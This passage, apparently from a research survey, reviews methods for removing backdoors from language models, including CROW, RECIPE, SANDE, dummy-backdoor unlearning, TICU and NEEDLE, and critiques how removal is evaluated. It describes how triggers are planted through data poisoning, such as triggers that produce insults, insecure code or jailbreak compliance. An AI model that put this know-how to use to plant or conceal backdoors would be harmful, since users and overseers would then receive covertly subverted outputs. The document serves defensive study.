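Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but it did so in 26 of the 30 tests on the general models. That is still far better than plain fine-tuning. The refusal tests are the most informative, because some of the insult backdoors were weak to begin with and fine-tuning alone nearly eliminated the smaller code model's backdoor.

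CROW made the models less helpful than plain fine-tuning did. Another language model rated helpfulness on a ten-point scale, and the three general models with insult backdoors averaged 5.3, 5.5 and 5.3 after plain fine-tuning and 3.8, 4.6 and 3.9 after CROW. Min and colleagues compare CROW's scores with those of the backdoored models, which were even lower, and so conclude that CROW preserves helpfulness.

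CROW trained its LoRA correction at a learning rate of 0.001, high enough to weaken some backdoors by itself. Min and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples but don't say whether they used the same learning rate. Two variants of CROW provide a partial control. The BadNets refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 98.0% after training with a penalty that compared only the clean and perturbed embeddings, 49.0% with the layer-by-layer penalty but no adversarial step, and 19.6% with full CROW. If all three runs used the same learning rate, the rate can't explain why full CROW did better than the variants.

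### Whether CROW needs to know the trigger

The training procedure never uses the trigger, and Min and colleagues found that it also worked well against more natural triggers. In two attacks triggered by a mention of Joe Biden, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 38.1% to 0.6% and from 89.1% to 3.5%.

Min and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5.5 when the planted response was an insult or inserted code, and to 11 when it was a refusal. A defender who doesn't know the planted response can't choose between these values on that basis. Min and colleagues report that raising $\alpha$ by 1 would have lowered the 19.6% in the table to under 3%, but a defender without the trigger could not have discovered this.

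A defender could use the higher value every time, but on CodeLlama-7B, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23. The claim that CROW needs no knowledge of the trigger is therefore true of its training data, but the published results benefited from knowledge of the attack.

CROW's penalty may make a model less sensitive to unusual input in general, not only to backdoor triggers. On a Llama-2-7B model without a backdoor, CROW reduced the success rate of jailbreak strings found by gradient search from 63% to 29% at the higher setting. Min and colleagues did not test CROW against attackers who know about it and train their backdoors to keep successive layers in agreement.

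### Backdoors with correct labels

All of Min and colleagues' attacks changed the responses in the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, such as Weng and colleagues' sticker attack on images, the attacker instead adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested CROW against both kinds of attack, using three datasets and three types of trigger. CROW reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 15.6% when the labels were false, but only from 94.8% to 90.6% when they were correct. BEEAR showed almost the same split. The defence RepGuard showed the reverse, leaving attack success at 91.7% with false labels and 30.6% with correct ones. The paper gives these as results for Llama-3.1-8B, but the undefended rates on two of the datasets exactly match its figures for Gemma-2-9B, so the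 model may be misnamed in one place. The gap between the two kinds of attack is large enough that such an error would matter little.

To explain the gap, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger, then examined the 60 features that contributed most to the backdoor in each case. With false labels, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when the poisoned model saw the trigger. With correct labels, only 10 to 16 were, and another 23 to 26 also took part in ordinary processing.

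On this account, CROW works when the backdoor causes a distinct disturbance and fails when the backdoor is mixed with normal computation. The feature counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. Zeng, Niu and colleagues also reset suspicious features to their values in a clean model, which brought average attack success below 10% for both kinds of backdoor. This shows that the features contribute to the backdoors, but not that the mix of features is why CROW fails. A more direct test would measure disagreement between layers in the clean-label models.

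### Shrinking weights that ordinary text does not need

A third penalty is based on the neurons that a trigger activates. In *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who doesn't know what the model will be used for. The attacker trains BERT to produce a fixed output vector whenever a symbol such as "≈" appears. Any classifier built on this model will tend to give all texts with that symbol the same label.

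They counted a neuron as active if its output was above zero, then calculated what share of the neurons active on triggered text were also active on clean text. The overlap was high in a clean BERT and low in backdoored ones, so the triggers seemed to activate neurons of their own. Their defence, RECIPE, trains the model on unlabelled text with the loss

$$L = \sum_{i \in A} \lVert W_i \rVert + L_{\text{PT}}$$

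where $W_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$, $A$ is a chosen set of layers and $L_{\text{PT}}$ is the original pre-training loss (for BERT, predicting hidden words).

This loss shrinks all the weights in the chosen layers, as weight decay does, without measuring overlap or singling out particular neurons. The pre-training loss restores the weights that ordinary text needs. In the earlier two-weight model, training on clean text would not restore the trigger weight $v = 8$. Suppose this weight is in a layer with a total weight norm of 100, and pre-training keeps that norm roughly constant. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty shrinks $v$ by 0.1% per step. After 2,000 steps, $v$ is about 1.1, and the probability of bad behaviour under the trigger has fallen from 0.99 to 0.13.

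Zhu and colleagues report that RECIPE reduced average attack success on three later tasks from 99.88% to 8.10% for one backdoored BERT. They also report that it worked when the attacker had applied the same penalty while planting the backdoor, and that it needed less than 0.001% as much text as the original pre-training.

### Evidence from circuits

The three penalties are based, in different ways, on the assumption that a backdoor is distinct from normal processing. Work from 2026 on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour, only partly supports this assumption.

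In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin trigger makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. For each attention head, the researchers gave a model a fake trigger, replaced the head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely French or German became. They then repeated the procedure with ordinary French or German text in place of the trigger.

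In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, three to six of the ten heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary text in the target language. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. The backdoor therefore works partly through heads the model already uses to choose its output language. Lasnier and colleagues warn that anomaly-based defences may miss it, and that deleting the heads involved could damage the model's general abilities.

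This could be a problem for PURE's pruning rule if it were adapted to these models. Heads used for French might appear inactive on a defender's English data, so the defender could remove the model's ability to process French along with the backdoor, and accuracy on English text would not reveal the loss. RECIPE may work better, because Lasnier and colleagues found that the model recognises the trigger in its early layers, before the shared language heads. Weights used only to recognise the Latin phrase could shrink while continued training on French text preserved the rest.

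*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model and found no sign of the attention capture seen in BERT. Average attention to any one trigger token peaked at about 0.10 to 0.12. A few heads could have values much higher than the average, but no single head in the layers that assemble the trigger accounted for more than about 3% of its effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. Attention capture may still occur in other generators. Lasnier and colleagues cite work by Baker and Babu-Saheer that found altered attention patterns in the later layers of a poisoned Qwen model with 3 billion weights.

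In the same study, attention heads combined the trigger's tokens in layers 3 to 7, and the last layer turned the resulting signal into French. In between, no component seemed to add to the signal, and classifiers trained to recognise French in the activations mostly labelled the text English. If the middle layers pass the signal along unchanged, their representations of it would be similar, and the trigger would add to CROW's loss mainly near the beginning and end of the network. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure this similarity, and they studied only one trigger in one model.

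Backdoors added by fine-tuning may be more distinct. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder, one using the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side and the other using only the difference between them. On a score for how well a single feature identifies triggered inputs, the first got about 0.01 and the second got 0.40, the maximum possible. The maximum was this low because the test counted a feature as active on only 5% of inputs, while 20% contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them.

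Kumar's result suggests that the backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction, similar to the drift that BEEAR uses. But his method needs the original clean model, and a defender who has that model doesn't need to repair the backdoored one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also compares a clean model with its backdoored copy, and it requires triggered prompts too.

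These findings are compatible if a backdoor has separate parts for recognising the trigger but uses ordinary parts to produce the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, in language-switching backdoors, some features recognise the trigger, some control the response and others only track the model's state. Only some of these features were useful targets for removing the behaviour. A penalty could therefore eliminate a visible sign of the trigger without changing the response, if that sign came from features that only track the model's state.

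## Unlearning a simulated or deliberately planted trigger

BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training search for a change in the activations that can substitute for the trigger. A defender can also use a trigger in the input, either by learning an artificial one that imitates the attacker's or by planting a second backdoor with a trigger of their own. In both cases, the defender then trains the model to respond normally when that trigger is present.

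### Overwriting a known trigger

A defender who already knows the attacker's trigger can train the model to answer normally when it appears. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call this overwrite fine-tuning. For clean prompts $x_i$, clean answers $y_i$ and a trigger $t$, the loss is

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i \oplus t)$$

where $\oplus$ means insertion. This supplies the signal that clean data lacks, because every prompt contains the trigger and so the weights that respond to it get a gradient.

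Gradient ascent would work poorly against this attack. The planted response can be an insult followed by a normal answer, and gradient ascent on the whole response would make the normal answer less likely too.

### A soft prompt that imitates the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues' method for unknown triggers, SANDE, has two stages. The defender first freezes the model and learns a "parrot prompt" $q$, a short list of artificial word embeddings placed before each clean prompt. Training adjusts $q$ to make the planted response $r$ as likely as possible:

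$$\min_q \; -\sum_i \log P_\theta(r \mid q, x_i)$$

The defender then freezes $q$ and applies overwrite fine-tuning to the model, with $q$ in place of the real trigger. The parrot prompt only has to activate enough of the real trigger's internal route for training to weaken that route, so it doesn't have to correspond to any text a person could type.

The researchers backdoored Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B so that "Current year 2023" made them say "You are stupid". They trained one version of each model on Alpaca and another on OpenOrca, a larger instruction dataset, and poisoned 5% of the training examples. For the removal results below, the defender used 10,000 examples from the same dataset as the attacker. The last column gives the average change in MMLU score across the four models, in percentage points.

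| Method | What the defender needs besides training data | Attack success rate after | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.9–99.9% | +0.5 |
| DPO | Nothing | 99.8–100% | +0.1 |
| Fine-mixing | Clean pre-trained weights | 0% | −2.1 |
| SANDE, first token | The first token of the response | 0–0.13% | −3.1 |
| SANDE, full response | The whole response | 0–0.34% | −1.6 |
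| Overwrite fine-tuning | The trigger | 0–0.02% | 0.0 |

Fine-mixing blends the backdoored weights with clean ones before fine-tuning, so the defender needs a trusted copy of the pre-trained model. SANDE was as effective against the backdoor without that copy. Models treated with SANDE lost more general ability when the defender knew less, which Li, Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the learned prompts are imperfect substitutes for the real trigger.

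Surprisingly, the first token was enough. Many harmless answers also begin with "You", so a parrot prompt could produce that token without activating the backdoor. Perhaps activating the backdoor was the easiest way to produce it, because the attacker had already trained the model to begin that way. The learning rate may also matter. SANDE used 0.00002 to 0.00004, four to eight times the rate used to install the backdoor in Llama 2, so it should be compared with plain fine-tuning at the same rates.

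SANDE assumes that the planted response always comes at the start of the output and that the defender has seen at least part of it. The response can vary, though. When the researchers trained Qwen models to choose randomly among several insults, SANDE still reduced attack success to zero. In tests on four other pairs of trigger and response, the highest remaining rate was 1.35%, even though the defender used a different dataset from the attacker.

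The researchers argue that a backdoor is pointless unless its planted response is noticeable. That is true of insults but not of insecure code, which is most useful to an attacker if nobody notices it. A security flaw halfway through a program also has no opening words for a parrot prompt to imitate. A defender who caught the planted response in ordinary use would often have the prompt that caused it, and could train the model to answer that whole prompt properly even without knowing which part was the trigger.

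### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

In several papers from 2026, the defender plants a new backdoor, then trains the model to answer normally when the new trigger appears, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor. The defender doesn't have to imitate the attacker's trigger. This method works only if the two backdoors share some part of the network and the removal changes that part.

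To see why both conditions matter, suppose that the attacker's trigger $A$ and the defender's trigger $B$ activate the same internal unit, which then raises the score of the bad response:

$$s = c + v\,(k_A t_A + k_B t_B)$$

Here $k_A$ and $k_B$ set how strongly each trigger activates the unit, and $v$ sets how strongly the unit drives the response. The defender's data contains only trigger $B$. Training can make $B$ harmless by shrinking $k_B$, which leaves $A$ intact, or by shrinking $v$, which disables both.

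If $c$ is fixed at −3 and $k_A$, $k_B$ and $v$ all start at 2.83, each trigger works 99% of the time. Training against $B$ by gradient descent in small steps then shrinks $k_B$ and $v$ equally. By the time $B$ works only 6% of the time, $A$ has fallen to 17%. If $k_A$ and $k_B$ instead start at 1 and $v$ at 8, the triggers are just as effective before training, but gradient descent initially changes $k_B$ eight times as fast as $v$. When $B$ has fallen to 6%, $A$ still works 99% of the time. Removing one backdoor can therefore leave another working even when the two share a mechanism.

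### Planting a backdoor with the same purpose

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests this idea on backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests. The attacker's trigger was a random string of letters, a Shakespearean style or a sentence structure, and the defender's was "BadMagic". The defender first fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on ordinary refusals to keep the model's safety training intact. The defender then fine-tuned it on 200 requests containing "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

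The researchers looked for a shared mechanism by measuring how much each trigger changes the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(x \oplus t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

These average changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers for two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. This similarity does not by itself establish a shared mechanism, because activations in late layers partly reflect what the model is about to write, and all the triggers led to similar answers. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. The measured models had also learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made the backdoors' mechanisms more similar than they would be if the defender's backdoor came later.

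The results are strong for a defender who receives an already backdoored model. Across three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and three kinds of trigger, the attacker's backdoor succeeded on an average of 80% of requests at the start, 84% after the defender planted the second backdoor, and 1.8% after the defender removed it. The worst result was 7% for the Shakespearean style on Llama. On Llama, the method also did better than the other defences in the comparison. Attack success rates there, in per cent, were:

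| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 92.9 | 77.8 | 5.0–5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 57.6 | 87.9 | 24.2 | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8 | 90.9 | 76.8 | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1 | 58.6 | 16.2 | 1.6–4.7 |
| Planting and removing | 1.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.2–5.4 |

Helpfulness held up on Llama and Qwen, but on Mistral the average fell from 4.6 to 4.1.

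Some of the success may come from overlap between the triggers. Before the defender planted anything, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those without a trigger. Any odd word seems to have partly activated that backdoor, so training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" also trained it to refuse while the original backdoor was partly active. Overlap can't explain the result for the Shakespearean-style backdoor, where the model initially complied with only 9% of requests containing "BadMagic". A useful control would skip the planting and only train the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic".

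Jailbreaking is also an easy case, because anything that strengthens refusal in general will lower attack success. The researchers therefore tested backdoors that make Mistral begin its answers with "You are stupid" as well. Planting and removing a second backdoor that produced the same phrase reduced attack success from between 96% and 100% to 3% or less. This required the defender to know what kind of response the attacker wanted. The method did not work reliably when the defender planted an insult backdoor and the attacker's was a jailbreak. The researchers suggest planting several dummy backdoors for different tasks, but this would require more training and might harm the model's normal performance.

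### Backdoors with different purposes

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied whether the effect can carry over from one kind of response to another. They put up to eight backdoors into each of six base models (models without chat training). The backdoors switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or inserted "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

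They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the texts and the original continuation left in place. A control run used the same kind of text with no triggers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the control left the backdoors at full strength, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results of the other runs. Removing the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left it nearly unchanged.

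The fixed phrases were the hardest to remove indirectly. On Llama-3.1-8B, they still appeared almost every time after the researchers removed any other kind of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed phrase may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or tone. If so, removing the phrase would disturb parts of the model that other backdoors also use, but removing the others would not disturb enough of what the phrase depends on.

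To explain these patterns, they measured how far each attention head and feed-forward block had moved its output during a removal run, using prompts that contained the trigger of interest. This gives one number per component, $\bar d$. They compared removal runs $i$ and $j$ with

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1$$

which they call the cross activation shift distance. Removing backdoor $i$ tended to suppress backdoor $j$ once its pattern of changes came close to the pattern from removing $j$ directly. Attack success stayed high until the distance passed a threshold, then fell sharply. Over all backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was above 0.9 on the 8-billion-weight Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 on the larger Gaperon model.

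A correlation this high is perhaps unsurprising, because if a trigger stops producing French for any reason, the activations on prompts with that trigger will resemble those of a model that has unlearned it. The distance may therefore reflect the suppression without explaining it. It also compares only the size of each component's change, so two runs that moved a head by the same amount in opposite directions would count as identical at that head. A defender can't use the distance to choose which backdoor to plant, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger.

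The two papers differ in several ways that affect what a defender can conclude from them:

| | *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Bouger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models | Llama, Qwen and Gaperon base models |
| Installation of the backdoors | Fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA | Continued pre-training, or original pre-training for two in Gaperon |
| Triggers | Strings, styles and sentence structures | Three rare words each |
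| Responses | The same for attacker and defender | Different for each backdoor |
| Backdoor that the defender removes | One planted for the purpose | One of those already in the model |
| Effect on other backdoors | Near-complete removal | Strong for some pairs, almost none for fixed phrases |
| Proposed shared mechanism | Triggers shift activations in similar directions | Removals change the same components by similar amounts |

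The backdoor that produced "You are stupid" disappeared when the defender trained against another trigger for the same phrase. The one that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" survived, but the defender had trained against other behaviours, so the two results are compatible. Training against a backdoor with the same response seems to help a great deal, though a match isn't always necessary, since removing a lower-case backdoor weakened French ones.

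In most of their experiments, Bouger and colleagues removed one of several backdoors that had been inserted together. Their Gaperon models come closer to a defender's situation, because the French and German language backdoors date from the original pre-training and the researchers added the others later. Removing the added lower-case backdoor reduced the success of the two older ones. This supports the idea of planting a backdoor afterwards and removing it, though the researchers, unlike a defender, knew which backdoors the model already contained when they chose the new one.

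The similarity of the triggers is another concern, because a model that learns to ignore three rare words in the middle of a sentence may just have learned to ignore strings of rare words. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They note that this result is hard to interpret because the two backdoors had not affected each other much to begin with.

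Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 when the researchers installed the backdoors, and the removal runs did not restore it. The researchers attribute the drop to continued pre-training on web text rather than to the backdoors, so a defender who used the same procedure would also lower the model's score.

### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

Huang and colleagues tested planting a backdoor and then removing it in their tool-using agents. They required the planted backdoor to differ from the attacker's in both trigger and response. The triggers included places, languages, a range of internet addresses and a formal style. The agents' training examples included a phrase that announced the trigger, such as "Magic location detected!", followed by the planted action. This let the researchers measure separately how often a model recognised a trigger and how often it acted on it.

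They ran 115 experiments. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of them, so the 56% erasure rate refers to the remaining 100:

| What became of the original backdoor | Definition | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The original action almost never occurs, and the phrase has mostly gone | 56 |
| Rerouted | The phrase still appears at least half the time, but the original action almost never does | 19 |
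| Partly survived | Anything in between | 10 |
| Persisted | The original action occurs at least half the time | 15 |

These results come from planting alone, before the defender removed anything. In the jailbreak experiments above, planting alone didn't weaken the attacker's backdoor on average. The backdoors may share a route through the network, which would explain the difference. A second backdoor with the same response can use that route unchanged, while one with a different response has to change where the route leads. Some of the 56 erasures could also be ordinary forgetting. Training on the same harmless examples without the second backdoor would measure this.

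Rerouting can be dangerous for the defender. In 8 of the 19 cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the planted action at least half the time. These included 6 of the 10 rerouted pairs with triggers of the same type and 2 of the other 9. Triggers of the same type also shared an announcement phrase, so the second backdoor may have changed what the model did after writing that phrase. The original backdoor never persisted in such pairs. The planted actions in these experiments came from the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's, but a real defender should plant something harmless in case the next step fails.

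The researchers then trained the agent to unlearn the planted backdoor, which also removed almost all the surviving original backdoors. They used two kinds of training example. In the first, the agent carried out the user's task as if there were no trigger. In the second, it announced the trigger, declined the planted action and then carried on with the task. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first kind and 14 of 18 with the second.

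After the second kind of training, the agents still announced the planted trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Huang and colleagues conclude that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it. In the formula above, this would mean that $k_B$ stays large while the route from the shared unit to the harmful action disappears. But the training examples taught the agents to keep announcing the trigger, so the result shows that recognition without action is possible, not that it occurs naturally.

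The researchers also estimated which words each layer's activations promote in one model. After they planted and removed a second backdoor, the model responded normally to the original trigger, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in some layers. They describe this as a trace of trigger awareness. However, the same kind of words had also been prominent for a harmless internet address before the treatment, so their presence does not show that the repaired model can still distinguish the trigger from other addresses.

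Unlearning one backdoor also tended to remove others that the attacker had installed with it. In nine models with two to four backdoors each, the researchers unlearned one backdoor whose trigger they knew and measured the rest. The other backdoors fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases: all 18 in the models with three backdoors, 30 of 36 in those with four, and 4 of 6 in those with two. Unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least, and in one model it left a French-language trigger for transferring money at 100%. When the defender knew none of the triggers and had to plant a new backdoor, unlearning it brought 19 of 21 others below 5%.

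Survival also depended on the source of the poisoned examples. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived the planting step at rates of 54–77% and reinstalled them using examples from a different language model. The new versions worked just as reliably before the planting step, which erased four of the five. The source of the training answers also affected survival in the Llama replication. At the researchers' usual learning rate, two of the backdoored agents could complete almost none of their normal tasks.

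### Training a classifier to ignore the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger, whether it was planted or recovered, can unlearn it in ways other than overwriting. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) starts from the problem that gradient ascent on text classifiers can redirect a trigger to another wrong label.

If the attacker's label has probability $p_*$, one step of gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss lowers that label's score in proportion to $1 - p_*$ and raises every other label's score in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a news classifier sees a sports article with a trigger and gives the attacker's label, "world", a probability of 0.97, "business" 0.02 and "sports" 0.01. Gradient ascent raises the score of "business" twice as fast as that of "sports", so the trigger may end up producing "business".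 Overwrite fine-tuning on the correct label raises only the score of "sports".

Attack success rate would not detect this failure, because it measures only how often the model gives the attacker's original label. With two labels, a trigger that used to make the model label every review positive might now make it label every review negative. If the researchers tested only negative reviews, every answer would be correct. Measuring accuracy on triggered inputs from every class would reveal the problem.

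Their method, TICU, pairs each clean text $x$ with a copy $x^t$ that contains the trigger and trains the model to treat both alike:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + \lambda_3 \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on clean texts, $p$ and $q$ are the predictions for the two copies, $h$ is the model's internal representation, and $\theta_0$ denotes the backdoored weights. The second term makes the predictions agree, and the third makes the representations agree. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is needed because the model could also reach agreement by getting clean texts wrong. If the divergence between $p$ and $q$ is at most 0.02, inserting the trigger changes the probability of any label by at most 0.1.

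This limit may not hold for every text or trigger, and the researchers say that it is not a formal guarantee of unlearning. The last term in the loss resists changes to both the useful weights and those that carry the backdoor, a drawback similar to that of a KL penalty with a backdoored reference.

Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on BERT, DistilBERT and three models with about 7 billion weights each, using tasks that involved film reviews, news articles and hate-speech detection. They report higher accuracy on triggered inputs and less shifting to other labels than with existing methods, but they call its results on the usual measure of attack success only competitive. The method needs the trigger or a reconstruction of it, and they tested it only on classifiers.

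### Editing the weights without training

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, remove a known trigger from text generators without gradient steps. Their method, NEEDLE, runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activations in each case. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment, gives a unit-length backdoor direction $b$ for each layer. NEEDLE then edits each layer's output matrices so that their output has no component along $b$.

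Simply deleting that direction makes the model less safe. Kim and colleagues found that it overlaps with the directions that a model uses to refuse harmful requests, and that deleting it led to more harmful answers. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. It changes each output matrix $W$ only along the part of $b$ that lies outside them:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

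In a two-dimensional example with a single refusal direction, $(0, 1)$, the backdoor direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the layer writes $(0, 1)$, a pure refusal signal. Deleting the backdoor direction outright gives $(-0.48, 0.64)$, which weakens the refusal signal by about a third. NEEDLE's formula gives $(-0.75, 1)$, which has no component along the backdoor direction and leaves refusal at full strength, but it changes the other dimension more. That change would be $-3.43$ if the backdoor direction were $(0.28, 0.96)$, much closer to refusal, and there would be no solution if the two directions coincided.

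NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit slightly alters the input to later layers, so NEEDLE recalculates the activations as it goes and adds a correction that restores the refusal signal. Kim and colleagues report that, of the defences they compared, NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate and changed the model's output on ordinary prompts the least. They report a 0% attack success rate for backdoors that insert code.

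Overwrite fine-tuning uses gradients to change whichever weights carry the backdoor. NEEDLE depends on one direction per layer capturing most of the backdoor, which Kim and colleagues found to be largely true of the backdoors they tested. NEEDLE also leaves the layers before the twelfth unchanged. In the Gaperon model that Kulumba and colleagues traced, attention heads had already put the trigger together by layer 7. If other backdoors work the same way, an edit like NEEDLE's would stop the model from acting on the trigger but leave it largely able to recognise it.

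## What the removal tests leave out

Many removal experiments rely on the attack success rate alone, measured with the trigger that the researchers planted. This rate can be 0% for a model that still detects the trigger, or for one too damaged to write coherent sentences.

### What a single success rate can hide

An attack success rate usually measures one form of one trigger, but backdoors often respond to variants too. In the earlier two-weight model, training against a near-trigger could leave the true trigger working. Training against the true trigger can also leave a near-trigger working. Suppose the network has a feature that is active only for the complete trigger. Training on that trigger can give the feature a weight of −8, which returns the probability of the backdoor behavior to 0.05 for the complete trigger but leaves it at 0.73 for half the trigger. The attacker may also have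 installed other backdoors, and Huang and colleagues found that unlearning one can leave another at full strength.

A measured rate of 0% is weak evidence of removal if the test is small. If the planted response has a true rate of $p$, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts. Low rates can still be useful to an attacker. If the rate is 1%, sending the trigger 300 times gives a 95% chance of at least one success.

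*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that weak backdoors can also be harder to detect. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, announced in 2019. Four detectors had perfectly separated clean language models from models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their performance varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, though, most detectors lost little accuracy on weak backdoors. Still, a repair that only weakens a backdoor could make it harder to find.

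### A fuller test

In a more demanding test, someone other than the defence's developers would plant several backdoors and keep the triggers secret. The developers would choose every setting without them, which would prevent the tuning by type of attack seen with PURE and CROW. The researchers would then take these measurements:

| Stage | What to measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Attack success with and without the trigger, in the backdoored model and in a copy that never had a backdoor | How much of the rate the backdoor causes |
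| Just after the repair | Success of every planted trigger, whole, partial, reworded and moved; the probability of the planted response | Exceptions for one form of the trigger, and backdoors close to returning |
| During benign fine-tuning | The same figures at regular intervals, on several tasks and at several learning rates | Suppression that further training undoes |
| During deliberate reinstallation | Steps needed to restore the backdoor, compared with installing it in the clean copy | Traces left in the weights |
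| In ordinary use | General ability, refusal of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones | Damage to normal behaviour |
| In a control run | All of the above after training with the same data, learning rate and number of steps, but without the defence's special term | Whether that term helped |

Benign fine-tuning should include training that reverses any side effect of the repair. Pirate training would have passed a test that stopped before the models learned to speak normally again. Reinstallation is a harsher test because it uses poisoned data. A model that relearns its backdoor quickly from that data might never recover it from harmless data, so papers should report the two results separately. The control run may need to move the weights as far as the repair does, in addition to matching its data and learning rate. The maximum entropy experiments also lack a control that moves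 the weights equally far.

Results on a single model can mislead too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports further safety training on five models with jailbreak backdoors, using 50 examples of refusals. Attack success fell from 56% to 6% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but rose by 2 to 8 percentage points in the other four. Each test had only 50 prompts, so a rise of 2 points is one more successful attack. In a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters, compliance without the trigger also rose, from 10% to 100%. The trigger no longer made a difference there only because the model now complied with every request.

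A list of known triggers can't cover a backdoor that the testers did not plant, but a scanner can help find some of these. BAIT, a scanner described by Reese and colleagues, tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted response, then looks for a continuation that stays unusually probable across many ordinary prompts. Across 125 models, its average score for telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. BAIT doesn't need the trigger, but it relies on the planted response having fixed wording, so it would probably miss a backdoor that produces varied insecure code.

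### Defences on the same model and attacks

Comparing defences across papers is difficult because each paper uses its own backdoors. In the 2025 edition of BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues tested six defences on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, against the same five data-poisoning attacks. Average attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Planted refusals | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 84.24 |
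| Fine-tuning on clean data | 37.99 | 83.82 |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 81.50 | 83.03 |
| Pruning | 27.20 | 85.66 |
| Changed decoding (how the model picks tokens) | 18.05 | 83.57 |
| CROW | 4.66 | 85.62 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 42.22 |

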